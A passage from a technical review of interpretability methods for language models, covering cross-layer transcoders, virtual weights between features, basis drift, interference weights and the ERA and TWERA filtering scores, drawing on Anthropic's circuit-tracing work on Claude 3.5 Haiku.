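The links were tested by deleting a matched predecessor and checking whether the later feature switched off. Deleting the closest match worked much better overall than deleting one chosen at random from the closest five, although the difference was small for predecessors in the MLP and attention outputs. The links therefore have some causal meaning.

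Basis drift could still cause errors in this method. If an MLP passes on an old feature along a different axis, the feature will match the MLP's output but not the previous stream, so the method will classify it as new. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) encodes a layer's stream vector with and without the MLP's output and subtracts the results. This measures more directly how much the MLP changed each feature, regardless of the angles between decoder vectors, but it requires running the model on text.

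### Virtual weights between features

The methods described so far track what the stream contains. To explain how one feature causes another, researchers use transcoders, which take the stream vector an MLP receives and predict the MLP's output. The virtual weight between two transcoder features is the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* points out that inserting transcoders and sparse autoencoders into a model makes the connections through its MLPs and OV matrices strictly linear, so researchers don't have to approximate them. But transcoders trained one layer at a time don't remove drift. If an MLP between two features re-encodes the first one, the virtual weight between them doesn't reflect that change, just as with raw neurons.

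Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address this with a cross-layer transcoder, developed at Anthropic. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l h_l)

ŷ_m = Σ W_dec,(l→m) a_l, summed over all layers l up to m

JumpReLU keeps only values above a threshold, and ŷ_m is the predicted output of the MLP in layer m. A feature s therefore has a separate decoder vector d_(s,m) for each MLP it writes to. Its virtual weight with a later feature t, whose encoder vector is e_t, adds up everything it has written before t's layer:

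V_st = e_t · Σ d_(s,m), summed over the layers m from s up to, but not including, t

In the earlier two-dimensional example, an early neuron wrote (1, 0) and a middle layer responded with (−1, 1). A single cross-layer feature can account for both writes, which sum to (0, 1). Its virtual weight is then correctly 1 with a reader of (0, 1) and 0 with a reader of (1, 0). Training favours this solution because it penalises active features, and one active feature usually incurs a smaller penalty than two.

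*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that much of a feature's decoder norm goes to layers after its own. The share was generally above 0.8 for features that don't resemble a single neuron, and around 0.5 for a distinct group of features in late layers that do.

The correction covers only MLPs, so V_st would miss erasure by attention heads. In GELU-4L, attention heads erased most of an earlier head's output. Ameisen and colleagues treat paths through attention separately because the strength of these paths depends on where the heads attend in a particular text.

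Cross-layer features can also hide real steps. For an analogy prompt (Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?), single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. The single-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, and this interaction disappeared from the simpler graph. Collapsing the path is convenient if the later layers only amplify the same information, but, as with translated virtual weights, correcting for the layers in between also hides what they compute.

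Ameisen and colleagues suggest that linear maps between layers, shared by all features, might capture most of the benefit of separate decoder vectors. Testing this would help show how much basis drift matters. If shared maps did nearly as well, the separate vectors would probably be learning mostly a common change of basis, whereas a much worse result would more likely mean they were learning computation specific to each feature.

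### Interference between features that never meet

Accounting for drift doesn't make virtual weights easy to interpret. Chance overlaps can still make them large, as in the tiny model described earlier, and a cross-layer transcoder can have millions of overlapping features. The resulting interference weights can connect features that are never active together, in which case they never affect the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

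In the 18-layer model, for example, Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features they connect were never active together.

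Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of co-activation, which is how strongly the source feature s is active when the target t is active. The simpler version is the expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA_st = V_st × average of (a_s if t is active, otherwise 0)

The second version, target-weighted ERA (TWERA), gives more weight to cases where the target is strongly active, since weak activations often have unrelated causes:

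TWERA_st = V_st × (average of a_s a_t) / (average of a_t)

A source feature might have a virtual weight of 5 to one target feature and 1 to another. If the source is never active with the first target, the TWERA for that connection is 0. Suppose the second target always has the same strength when active, and the source's activation at those times is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. The TWERA for the second connection is then 1 × 1 = 1, so it ranks above the first despite its smaller virtual weight. For the game-name feature, this reordering removed many unrelated connections and kept the most interpretable ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

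TWERA gives some extremely small virtual weights high scores because their features are so often active together, so its ranking can reflect the texts more than the weights. It also discards important inhibitory connections, because when one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together. It cannot repair the effects of drift either, since a virtual weight that drift has reduced to zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by.

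Restricting the analysis to a narrow task also helps. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of these problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features that detect when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 feed into features for sums ending in 5.

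Better filtering may not be enough to interpret a whole model. In the tiny model, researchers measured how individual virtual weights affected prediction error and found that about 48% of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Removing all interference would still leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

### Agreement with interventions

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use their transcoder to build attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another on a single prompt. The edges combine virtual weights with paths through attention. To test the graphs, they deleted features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The graphs' predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

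This is good evidence for the graphs but weaker evidence for virtual weights alone, because influence includes attention and indirect paths. The intervention is also not fully independent of the prediction, since it fixes the outputs of several MLPs at values computed from the feature's own decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are almost bound to confirm direct connections if attention patterns are also frozen.

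A more demanding test made the same small change to the original model and to the version built from transcoder features, and compared how the change spread. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies compounded with every layer after that, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. This may be partly because the transcoder version keeps each vector's normalisation factor fixed.

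Single-layer transcoders achieved broadly similar cosines, though in the largest of them, errors in the size of effects grew slightly faster after several layers. Writing to many layers therefore makes explanations much shorter but predictions about distant layers only modestly better. The method is least faithful over long distances, where basis drift should matter most.

### The price of a substitute model

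Virtual weights between transcoder features are weights of a substitute for the model. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features left an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. (These were harder than average, since they excluded tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence.)

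Ameisen and colleagues make the substitute model match the original model exactly on a given prompt by adding the missing part of each MLP's output back as a constant and freezing the attention patterns. The adjusted substitute is valid only for that prompt, and it may compute the same output differently. Oskin's objection to explaining one model with another also applies here.

Freezing attention also leaves out computations that older methods could explain, such as those of induction heads. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards in this case.

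The method also depends on data at two stages. Training used about 3 billion tokens for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 16 billion for Haiku, and TWERA then needs activations from more text. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take roughly 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. A trained transcoder's virtual weights are the same for every text, but they cover only features common enough in the training data for it to learn.

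Unusual inputs can therefore be the hardest to explain. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. The graph at the scrambled words was almost entirely reconstruction error, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.
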